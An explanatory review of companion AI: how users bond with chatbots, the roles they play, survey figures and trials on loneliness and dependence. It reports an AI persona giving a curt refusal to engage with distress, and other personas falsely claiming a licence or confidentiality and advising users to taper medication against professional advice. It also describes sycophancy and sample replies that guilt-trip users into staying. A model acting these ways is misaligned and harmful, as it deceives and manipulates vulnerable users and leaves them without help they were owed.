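# What kinds of relationship a companion AI should let users form with it

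## What companion AI is and how a relationship with it forms

Companion AI is any AI system that a person uses for continuing emotional or social interaction, whether or not the developer built it for that. People talk to these systems over weeks or years and treat them as friends, confidants, partners or relatives. As early as the 1960s, people who typed to ELIZA, a short script by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy, which horrified him. Today's products run on large language models, which can hold a fluent conversation about almost anything.

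A companion's relational role is the social part it plays for a user, such as friend, coach, partner or parent, and the expectations that come with it. Its persona is the name, character and manner that a developer or user gives it. The same persona can take on several roles over time. For example, a character called Sam may start as a running coach and later become a boyfriend. *Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 interactions with AI companions into ten roles, including soulmate, twin, guardian and artist, and found that the most common kinds of conversation were support, romance and knowledge.

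### Three kinds of product

Dedicated companion apps offer a relationship as the product. Replika users customise a companion's appearance and personality, and Character.AI users build characters and chat with them. By 2024 Replika had over 30 million registered users and Character.AI had 20 million users, according to figures collected in *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), though registration is weak evidence that someone kept using the app. According to Robb, of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, a smaller app called Nomi lets one user keep several companions, each with its own backstory, and put them in a group chat.

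Other companies place companion characters inside a larger product. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI added a "companion mode" to its chatbot Grok, with characters including Ani, a highly sexualised anime persona (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Meta has put AI characters into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, which people already use for other reasons.

Some users turn general-purpose assistants, chatbots built for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, into companions. Their makers did not design them expressly for this (Lee, Bo and colleagues, *Large Language Lovers*, 2026), yet they account for much of the social use of AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal ends. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8%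 had used Character.AI. A company can therefore have a companion product without having decided to make one.

### What produces the bond

A chat model writes each reply from the text the software supplies: the developer's instructions, any stored notes about the user, and the conversation so far. The model itself does not ordinarily change as a user talks to it. A bond starts with the continuity the user experiences from day to day, which comes mostly from that text.

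The same instructions open every conversation, so the user finds the same name and sense of humour each time and learns what to expect. People apply social rules to computers in response to slight cues, and companion apps supply many. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 30 people in romances with AI, lists emotional displays, first-person pronouns, emoticons and a visible typing indicator as such cues.

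Memory gives the relationship "a shared past" and lets the user treat the companion as one entity over time, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. To keep it that way, users in the study maintained biographies, corrected details that had dropped out, saved prompts, and copied old histories across when continuity failed. An update can undo this work and leave the user feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual, which is known as identity discontinuity. The grief that follows may be disenfranchised, meaning that other people do not recognise the loss as real.

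It also matters that a companion is available at any hour and requires little of the user. Pang and colleagues describe how the user need not fear rejection or attend to anyone else's needs. In the Elon survey, 38% said they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), an opinion piece from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall both comfort people and make them dependent. The worrying case is called emotional reliance, an attachment to the AI that displaces real-world support or interferes with daily life. Many people use a companion every day without meeting that definition.

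The replies are usually agreeable. Developers tune chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like warmth and agreement. The best-known case is GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model whose manner OpenAI described as "overly flattering or agreeable". Lee and colleagues think this may have led to deeper connections than the developers intended. Of the users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 55% said that AI validates their feelings and 35% said that their bot at times agrees with them too much.

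Finally, disclosure that the AI appears to return helps a relationship form. Between people, closeness grows when one person confides something and the other responds in kind. A companion can immediately produce such a response. A user who admits to feeling like a failure gets a tender reply, perhaps with a confession from the character, and confides more next time. In the same survey, 39% had told AI things that they would not tell other people, and 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites studies in which Replika users in turn offered the AI empathy and affection out of concern for its supposed well-being. In Tait's *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (2026), computational social scientist Ryan Boyd says that the feeling of being seen comes entirely from the human side.

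Such an exchange can lead to escalation of intimacy, in which the user or the AI moves towards more affection, exclusivity, commitment or sexual content. It can also lead to romantic role-play, with the AI speaking as the user's lover or partner. Another possible result is role ambiguity, where the user may no longer be sure which role the AI is playing, or whether "I love you" was a line in a story.

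Most of this evidence comes from people describing a bond they had already formed. It makes each ingredient plausible but doesn't show which matter most, and a designer couldn't use it to predict how much attachment would remain if one were removed.

### Who sets the role

Several parties shape the role an AI plays in its relationship with a user, and they may disagree. The company does so first, through marketing that sets users' expectations. Replika and Character.AI market themselves as companions, so new users arrive expecting company, unlike someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet.

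Model training sets defaults such as how warm the model is, how readily it flirts, and how it responds when a user declares love. Because many people use the same model, changing these defaults alters all their relationships at once. Lee and colleagues found that people with AI companions experienced the companies' interventions, such as retiring models and adding guardrails, as more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public.

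The developer gives the trained model written instructions, which can make it act as a homework tutor in one app and a jealous girlfriend in another. The instructions can also rule out certain roles. On services where users publish characters, another user may have written many of these instructions.

The user then customises what is left. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their bot how to treat them, 19% had named it, 16% had customised its personality and 16% had given it a gender. A committed minority goes much further. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe users who ask the companion to write down its own style, save the description as its "voice DNA", and paste it back in when the companion drifts from that style. One user had a document of parameters for the companion's mood, health, hunger and how well it had slept, and drew a random number for each before a chat so that the character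 would vary as a person does. Others give the companion feedback, praising lines they like and objecting to any that sound like "a default bot". Rob, a software engineer in Tait's article, wrote his own platform to run his AI girlfriend Lani on several language models at once.

Finally, a role can change gradually over many conversations without anyone deciding on it, which is called role drift. Most participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had come to a chatbot for tasks such as school assignments or planning but ended up relying on it for emotional support, often because other support was unavailable. The shift was so gradual that many did not notice it. One interviewee in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) began by asking for a cookie recipe, and the habit "snowballed" across Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT. Drift can also make a user less involved. Another participant, once intensely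 involved, now thinks of the companion as part of "a little zoo" inside the computer and looks in from time to time.

Two studies offer modest evidence that people come to use chatbots more for companionship over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) questioned people twice. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the second round, the number who described some companionship-oriented use rose from 173 to 217, but the share who described a "supportive companion" barely changed, from 40.2% to 42.3%. These figures exclude anyone who stopped using chatbots between rounds. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) labelled real ChatGPT conversations turn by turn. Users treated ChatGPT as an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. The companion role became more common over time and occurred mostly in voice conversations.

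### Vera, and how often it happens that way

Tait describes one such drift from the start. Vera (a pseudonym) is a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, unemployed and married to a man who works a lot. Her friends and family live in another country, and she has an autoimmune disorder. In 2023 she began using AI for small things, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food or writing a little poem, and she found Claude personable and intuitive. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Claude later became Theodore Trovato, a 38-year-old woodworking enthusiast with brown eyes, whom she soon nicknamed Teddy. In November 2025 she and the persona declared their love for each other.

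Vera's relationship with Teddy began with a general-purpose assistant, Anthropic's Claude. She liked the manner its training had produced and supplied the persona herself, and much of the relationship then developed through two years of ordinary use. It also grew partly out of her circumstances, since she said the alternative was talking to herself or the dogs. The article also prints Teddy's account of how her self-esteem has improved, but a customised model generated that text about its own user, and it adds nothing to what Vera herself reports.

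Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to measure how often such relationships begin by accident. They used a language model to label the 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, which then had about 27,000 members. In 10.2% of the posts, the writer had entered the relationship unintentionally, most often through productivity work. In 6.5%, the writer had sought a companion for a relationship, relief from loneliness or therapeutic support.

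Those are shares of posts, so they don't show how many members sought a partner. Five in six posts don't mention how the relationship began, and about 61% of the rest describe an unintended start. That figure is uncertain, both because a second language model agreed only moderately with the first one's labels across the study and because newcomers to the forum habitually stress that they never went looking. The researchers think newcomers say this to present themselves as rational people who happened upon love. Still, unplanned starts would be rare only if a great many of these accounts were untrue, and Vera's path looks ordinary in this community.

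The forum's members also mention ChatGPT in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6%, and Replika in 1.6%. These figures probably overstate the gap, because Replika's users have their own forum.

### How many people do this

Published figures for companion AI use range from 4% to 72%, largely because the surveys differ in their questions and in the people they cover. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ran the Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026*, the largest survey of American adults cited here. It has a question that names companionship. The Elon survey combines seven uses, including amusing oneself. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) counts anyone who has ever tried a companion app. Gallup surveyed young people, as Gault (2026) reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, and Common Sense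 Media's 2025 survey covered American teenagers.

| Survey | People asked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Same | Same | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | 4,031 US adult internet users | Any of seven personal or social uses in six months, entertainment included | 27% |
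| Same | Same | Romantic chat in six months | about 2.4% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Ever used a companion app | 35% |
| Same | Same | Frequent user of one | 8% |
| Gallup, from Gault, 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, from Robb, 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Have used AI companions | 72% |

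In the Elon survey, 27% of adults online were companion users, and 9% of those users had used AI for romantic chat, which comes to about 2% of adults online. This estimate rests on roughly 90 people, and a single romantic chat in six months would have been enough to count. The share of American adults who regard an AI as their partner is presumably smaller. Friendship is more common. Of the companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, which comes to about 8% of adults online.

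Romance is far more common among committed users. Pang and colleagues cite a 2023 figure that about 40% of Replika's users described their AI as a romantic partner or spouse. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) analysed 5,504 posts from eight companion communities on Reddit. Among the 970 posts that focused on a relationship, companionship and romance each made up about 46%, and sexual content made up 8%. So a developer's estimate of how many users want romance depends heavily on which product it runs.

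The figures also vary with age. One in five American adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, twice the share for all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The two surveys of younger people include minors. A product can treat minors differently only if it has some form of age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. Neither survey's headline figure distinguishes teenagers who tried a character once from those who talk to one every night, or friendships from romantic relationships.

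## Choosing which roles the product offers

A developer has to choose roles early, because the same reply can be fine in one role and wrong in another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have no one to talk to. The chatbot answers that it can't discuss their personal life, changes the subject and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This looks like a malfunction in a mental health screening app, but it may be a reasonable limit in a maths tutor. An article in Stuff South Africa about a similar exchange describes changing the subject as clearly inappropriate for a friend or romantic partner.

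### Relational norms

Relational norms are the expectations that people attach to a type of relationship. Earp and colleagues group them under four functions:

- Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything back.
- Transaction means keeping track of benefits and returning them in fair proportion.
- Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority.
- Mating covers sexual and romantic bonds.

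Each relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others. Close friends expect care from each other, usually avoid keeping track of who owes what, and often avoid romance. Romantic partners expect care and mating, and in egalitarian societies they expect little hierarchy. Parents are expected to care for young children and have authority over them, and almost every society forbids mating between them. So a sexual remark that draws on intimate details may be welcome from a partner but objectionable from a boss. In US samples, these norms predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

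The model describes what people expect and doesn't establish that they are right to expect it. Norms also vary between societies and change over time, as when doctors gave up some of their authority over patients. Developers can use the model to see that calling a character a "friend" or "coach" brings a set of expectations, including some nobody at the company has thought about.

### Where the comparison with people fails

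Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems are not sentient. If so, an AI has no welfare, and a user can't benefit it and owes it nothing. But the AI can still act as though it has needs, and a user who feels indebted may give it time, personal data or money in return, all of which go to the company.

The other large difference is that a company controls the companion. Earp and colleagues compare this arrangement to parents hiring a nanny, who cares for the child under a contract with the parents. Decent parents would prepare the child if the nanny had to leave, but a company has no such built-in concern for its users. It can change the companion's price, personality or even role, as Replika did when an update stopped its companions from returning sexual advances.

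When a role is built on care, frequent reminders that the companion's affection depends on software and payment will hurt some users. If the product rarely mentions this, though, some will believe the companion cares about their interests and confide more than they otherwise would.

People judge relationships with AI by somewhat different norms from relationships between humans. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults to imagine the world ten years from now and rate how each party should behave in seven relationships. Some participants rated relationships between two humans, and others rated relationships between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying care and mating norms to the AI. They also wanted humans to have equal or greater authority in nearly every relationship, even when the human was a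 student and the AI was the teacher. Participants were members of the public judging an imagined future, so people who already have an AI friend or partner may well disagree. Still, the result suggests that developers can't work out how an AI friend should behave just from the norms for human friends.

### What users report in different roles

Few studies compare roles. *Frictionless Love* does, using 248,830 posts written up to October 2025 in seven Reddit communities. About 62% of the posts came from the Replika community and 28% from the Character.AI community, where the researchers sampled only posts with a high popularity score.

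The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3, to pick out the 8,207 interactions, meaning exchanges in which a person expressed a need and the AI responded. For each one, the model looked for figurative descriptions of the AI and completed a sentence of the form "AI is like a friend because...". For example, one user wrote that Leo, "my bestie", had suggested a film on a bad night. Software then grouped the stated reasons by similarity, and the researchers merged the groups into the ten roles. Friend made up 36% of interactions, romantic partner 31%, coach 13% and therapist 5%.

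The model also wrote a sentence for each benefit or harm it found. Emotional support appeared as a benefit in every role and distress was the most widespread harm, but the other benefits and harms varied by role.

| Role | Benefits more typical of the role | Harms more typical of the role |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, romantic partner, soulmate | Emotional connection and intimacy | Emotional disruption, crossed boundaries, damage to relationships |
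| Coach, guardian, caretaker | Guidance, protection, practical help | Unsafe advice or behaviour, breakdowns in the interaction, inappropriate control or aggression |
| Artist, philosopher | Creativity, curiosity | Echo chambers, manipulation of behaviour, misunderstandings |
| Twin | Self-discovery | Confusion about identity, discomfort |

Finally, the model marked signs of behavioural addiction, using a framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The six signs were:

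- the chatbot dominates the person's thoughts and routines
- the person uses it to regulate their mood
- attachment deepens
- it disrupts the rest of life
- stopping causes anxiety
- attempts to quit fail

Mood regulation was the most common sign across roles and appeared in 38% of romantic-partner interactions. The chatbot dominated the person's thoughts and routines in 32% of soulmate interactions and 29% of romantic-partner ones. But disruption to daily life was most common with coaches, at 25%, followed by guardians at 19% and friends at 17%.

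The coach result is surprising, but it can be explained without supposing that coaching does harm. People whose work or relationships are already going badly have more reason to ask for guidance. People with unusually good or bad experiences are also more likely to post. And "coach" here describes what the AI did in one exchange, not the kind of product, so some of these coaches may have been AI boyfriends giving advice. The study's example is a user who wrote of a companion, "He actually helps me grow."

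The labels are uncertain too. In a check on 40 interactions, the model's labels matched human labels 93% of the time for harms and 80% for signs of addiction. The study also treats one cheerful post as evidence of a harm and two signs of addiction. In it, a user who had sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito reported "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work".

The researchers make no causal claim, and posts by self-selected users couldn't support one. Randomised trials can support causal claims, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran some with 3,532 people in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. *Frictionless Love* recommends stricter rules for high-risk roles and names romance as an example. Its figures are a reason not to assume that practical roles are safe, but they can't be used to rank the roles by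 danger.

### Friend

People who want an AI friend often want to be heard without being a burden. Users quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) said they disclosed difficult feelings to AI for this reason, and one trusted it more than some friends. In *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a clinical commentary that reviews earlier research, Grohol (2026) describes loneliness as the experience of being unseen and unheard, and accepts that a responsive chatbot can relieve it even when the user knows it is a chatbot. He also warns that lonely people are more likely to take up chatbots, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, and that the long-term effects are poorly understood.

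A companion AI can't offer loyalty. A human friend helps you for your own sake and has limited time, so choosing to spend an evening with you is a sign of loyalty. The AI gives up nothing by giving you its attention, which may end when your subscription does. Earp and colleagues point out that people don't normally pay a close friend to listen.

An AI friend shouldn't invent needs to make a user feel guilty, promise to be there forever, or belittle the user's other friends. Grohol distinguishes people who use a companion as a bridge back to human company from those who use it as a retreat. A companion can help users reconnect with people by remembering, for example, that a user meant to call their sister and asking how it went. Grohol also wants evaluations to track users' human relationships, because satisfaction ratings would miss a gradual withdrawal from other people.

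### Coach or tutor

A coach or tutor offers knowledge, structure and someone to report to. In *Frictionless Love*, 40% of coach interactions involved seeking knowledge. This role seems to imply less intimacy than the others, but it does imply authority. An AI arguably can't take responsibility for bad advice as a human coach can, yet Earp and colleagues expect people to defer to a system that keeps being right. The AI coach therefore needs to explain its advice, admit uncertainty, and send medical or legal questions to someone qualified.

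The AI's role also tends to expand. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it, expecting it to be able to handle this. General-purpose assistants make the problem worse because a user may treat one as secretary, adviser and confidant in a single afternoon. Earp and colleagues suggest giving a system one primary role and carefully limited secondary ones. A tutor could then respond kindly to a distressed student and refer them to a person without becoming the student's friend. They also suggest surveying users from time to time about how they see their relationship with the AI, which would reveal changes in its role that the company hadn't noticed.

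Coaching also raises the question of whether the AI should ever overrule users for their own good. Earp and colleagues propose letting competent adults choose this in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. For example, someone could ask a coach to end any chat after midnight, even if they later plead for ten more minutes.

### Therapist

People turn to AI for therapy largely because they can't get it elsewhere. Grohol cites a national study in which only 18.5% of US psychiatrists could see new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. A machine may also have an advantage, since people in one experiment he describes reported more symptoms of depression and trauma to a computer agent than to a human interviewer.

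In a randomised trial, young adults who used Woebot, a chatbot built around cognitive behavioural therapy, had fewer depressive symptoms after two weeks than people given only information. A review of such trials found small to moderate improvements in depression and anxiety. Grohol notes the trials' weak comparison groups and short follow-ups, and he limits the positive findings to purpose-built tools. A general chatbot has no clinical protocol and may invent medical facts. Its tendency to agree is also a bigger problem in a therapist role than in other roles, because a therapist's job includes challenging distorted beliefs. In a crisis, the chatbot can't check that someone followed a safety plan, and it has no legal duty of care. Grohol calls adding a hotline number to every conversation "a liability hedge" and asks for a designed route to human help.

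*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report by two US consumer groups, describes a test of five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on the companion app Character.AI. A researcher posed as an adult who took antidepressants and disliked them, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. All five said the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data. One falsely claimed to be licensed.

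The characters were cautious at first. When the tester first talked of stopping the medication, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether a doctor knew. About 50 messages later, it gave the tester a plan for reducing the dose, then said to "forget the professional advice for a moment". A psychiatrist character resisted for longer but also offered a plan. An exercise with one tester and one conversation per character can't establish how often this happens, but a short test would have missed the problem. Character.AI's rules already forbade characters that give medical advice.

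American states have responded mainly by using their power to license professions. Illinois and Nevada banned AI treatment of mental health in 2025, Newsday reported, while Utah permitted therapy chatbots on conditions such as protecting health information. Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation but exempts peer support and apps sold purely as self-help (Quartz, 2026). Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Colorado's ban took effect on August 12, and Vermont's law exempts approved research (Digital Health Insights, 2026). California's SB 903, as amended in April 2026, would also reserve psychotherapy for licensed professionals. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists associations of psychologists and therapists among the bill's sponsors.

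Other laws target AI that poses as a professional. Tennessee and Idaho forbid chatbots to present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. California's AB 489 bars AI developers from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Nebraska requires conversational AI to disclose that it isn't human and forbids services to present themselves as designed for professional mental health care, according to another firm, Hooper, Lundy & Bookman.

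The case for rules against AI posing as a licensed professional is strong, since nobody benefits from a false claim to hold a licence. Outright bans on AI therapy are harder to judge. They affect products that call themselves therapy most, including the purpose-built tools supported by trial evidence, while people can still confide in a general assistant that makes no such claim. The head of one mental health app told Newsday that millions of people already use these tools and are "not going back".

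A companion company can let its characters listen and suggest ordinary ways of coping without settling that argument. It can also keep professional titles, diagnosis and medication plans out of every persona, including those that users write. Offering the therapist role itself means building a different product, one that needs clinicians, trials and legal advice.

### Family member or recreated dead relative

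Someone who asks an AI to be a mother or an older brother may want guidance and unconditional acceptance, perhaps because their own family gave them little. The AI can say what a relative might say, but it can't raise anyone or take responsibility for them. It also shares no history with the user except what the user has told it. Parents have authority as well as caring for their children, so a sentence like "I know what's best for you" may influence a user more from an AI parent than from an AI friend.

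A family role needs a fixed rule against romantic or sexual content, even if the same app allows it elsewhere. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, discussants complained that systems brought romantic or sexual undertones into family role-play that nobody had meant to be romantic.

Recreating a dead relative goes further, because the persona imitates someone who existed. A developer can train or prompt a model with a person's messages and recordings so that it writes as they did. A bereaved user may want to hear that person's way of speaking again, say something they never got to say, or ask for forgiveness. The model's replies aren't reports of what the dead person thought. If a daughter asks whether her father was proud of her and the model warmly says yes, she learns nothing about him, but she may remember the reply as his opinion.

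Earp and colleagues deliberately leave open how relational norms apply to copies of particular people, and Manzini and colleagues say only that such copies may seem even more human than other assistants. The safeguards for simulating someone who has died therefore rest more on reasoning than on evidence. The person should have agreed while alive, since they can't object now, and other relatives may not want a simulated parent at family gatherings. The persona shouldn't invent memories, give opinions on the will or the funeral, or contact the user first. It also needs a planned ending. A company that shuts down such a service, or sends a payment reminder in the voice of someone's mother, could renew a family's grief. Until someone has studied these products with bereaved people, a general companion app has good reason not to offer them, and to respond to a request like "be my dad, he died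 in March" by talking with the user about their father.

### Romantic partner

Users of this role seek affection and the feeling of being wanted. A 37-year-old Replika user quoted by PsyPost said it made her feel "valuable and wanted", unlike her exes, and others in the same study had role-played marriage or pregnancy. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied used the AI to supplement or enrich a human relationship rather than replace one.

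Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, followed 16 emerging adults with AI partners through diaries and interviews. Participants reported better wellbeing and new social skills, and some gained the confidence to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. Participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and felt less interested in dating people. Four made remarks suggesting that the AI might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

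Grohol sees the same mixture and considers the risks more serious than in friendship. A partner with no needs of its own may make ordinary human friction seem like a fault. It may also let an anxious person avoid rejection indefinitely, so they never learn whether their fears were justified. He admits that research on this role is at an early stage and mostly observational.

A romantic partner is expected to offer desire and commitment, but an AI can supply only the behaviour that goes with them, and users notice the gap. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that people were unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity should apply to an AI partner. One woman was upset when her AI partner went against her expectations of commitment during a role-played date. A developer that offers this role should therefore decide how the character handles jealousy, other partners and breaking up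 before users find out by accident. The developer should never use the character's affection to sell an upgrade, and it should treat intimate chats as among the most sensitive data it holds. Whether adults should have the option of a romantic AI partner is a separate dispute.

### One message in four roles

Suppose an adult writes late in the evening, "I feel low, stay up with me tonight", and nothing earlier in the conversation suggests danger. A friend who agreed would be making a sacrifice, because they would be tired the next day too. An AI gives up nothing by agreeing, so it can say yes every night while the user keeps losing sleep.

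| Role | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | "I'm sorry, that sounds rough. What happened today? Let's talk for a while and then get you to bed. Is Priya around tomorrow?" | "Always. I'm the only one who's ever there for you, and I'd be so lonely if you left." |
| Running coach | "Sorry tonight is hard. Forget the morning run if you need to. I'm not the best help with this, but is there someone you could ring?" | "I can only discuss training. Shall we look at your split times?" |
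| Therapist (a tool that a clinic supervises) | "How bad is it tonight? Are you having any thoughts of hurting yourself? I'm a program, but I can connect you to the clinic's night line." | "As your therapist, I promise this stays between us. There's no need to bother your doctor." |
| Romantic partner | "Come here, love. Tell me about it while you get ready for bed, and we'll pick it up again tomorrow." | "If you loved me you wouldn't even think about sleeping. Don't leave me." |

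The friend and the partner offer company because refusing it would break the norm of care that defines those roles. The coach offers less company but still acknowledges what the user said. The clinic's tool asks about self-harm at once because its user may reasonably believe that someone responsible is assessing them. If the user hinted at suicide, the friend, partner or coach would also have to ask about it and help them reach a person.

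A good answer also depends on how often the user has asked. If they have sent the same message every night for a month, the friend's reply is no longer good enough. A real friend would say that this has been going on for weeks and ask what else might help. The companion can do the same only if its developer has given it a memory that records the pattern and has instructed it to bring the pattern up.

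## Judging whether the relationship helps or harms the user

A user who writes to a companion every night may be getting through a bad month or may be giving up on other people, and the chat log can look similar in both cases. To tell the difference, a developer has to learn something about the rest of the user's life. Time spent in the app is a poor measure of whether the companion is helping, because it can rise as someone becomes dependent.

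### What to measure

Researchers mostly track five outcomes: loneliness, time with people, emotional reliance, compulsive use, and distress when access stops. Someone with many friends can still feel lonely, so careful studies measure social contact separately. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. In trials for the UK AI Security Institute, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. At the end of the month, they also let people choose whether to spend time saying goodbye to the AI.

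| Outcome | How researchers measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Questions about feeling left out or lacking companionship | Relief straight after a chat may not last |
| Time with people | Reports of how many people someone saw, and for how long | It leaves out whether the contact was any good |
| Emotional reliance | Questions about needing the chatbot | The user may have nobody else to rely on |
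| Compulsive use | Questions about excessive use that causes problems | Long hours alone don't show compulsion |
| Distress when access stops | Ratings of sadness at parting, or the choice to say goodbye | People also miss things that were good for them |

A study's design limits what it can show about whether a relationship with a companion AI helps or harms the user. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference probably comes from the treatment. But the result also depends on what the comparison group was doing. Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can see which change came first, while a single survey shows only that two things occur together. Interviews can help explain how something happens but can't measure how common it is.

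Most of the effects below are small. Researchers often express them in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations, a random person from the better-off group would score better than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time.

### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

Talking to a companion can make people feel less lonely straight away. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were an average of 0.2 standard deviations less lonely after each day's session than before it. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, and the researchers suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt caring. The study is therefore better evidence of relief after a session than of a lasting change.

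The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how the university's researchers looked for a lasting change in 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, some students chatted daily with Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam left students in a less negative mood than journaling did but had no more effect on their loneliness.

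Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to show it empathy in return. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, a warmer chatbot wouldn't fix the problem. There are other possible explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the paired students had already met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. New students are also surrounded by potential friends, and the researchers accept that a companion could do more for an isolated older person.

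*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial, found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships between people who chatted with a companion for at least ten minutes a day and people who played word games. But over the first two weeks, the chatbot group reported a growing desire to connect with other people, which is evidence against the idea that companions always make people withdraw.

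The most favourable result comes from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on students. Students became less lonely over the semester as they settled in, whether or not they were given the app, but loneliness fell faster among those who were. They also gained in belonging and resilience. Flourish was built to improve wellbeing, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of a character who plays someone's boyfriend.

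### Trials that change how the AI behaves

Developers usually need to know which version of a product is better for people, and some trials compare versions. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

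After adjusting for time spent chatting, the researchers found that people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people using text. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients were only −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent than those with a free choice of topic. Voice users chatted for about six minutes a day, against just over four for text users, so adjusting for time weakens the comparison by removing part of the voice's effect and letting people's choices about how long to chat influence the result.

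Loneliness fell a little across the whole trial, and so did socialising with real people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. It therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

Kirk and colleagues varied warmth much more precisely. In the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, they found a direction that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding that direction made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. By varying the amount, they made five versions of the model, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal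 matters or UK politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also ended up about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction.

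Among individual participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. When the warm version also came with personal conversations, there was one additional person for every 11. These are early signs of dependence, not diagnoses of addiction, in people who chatted for a few minutes a day.

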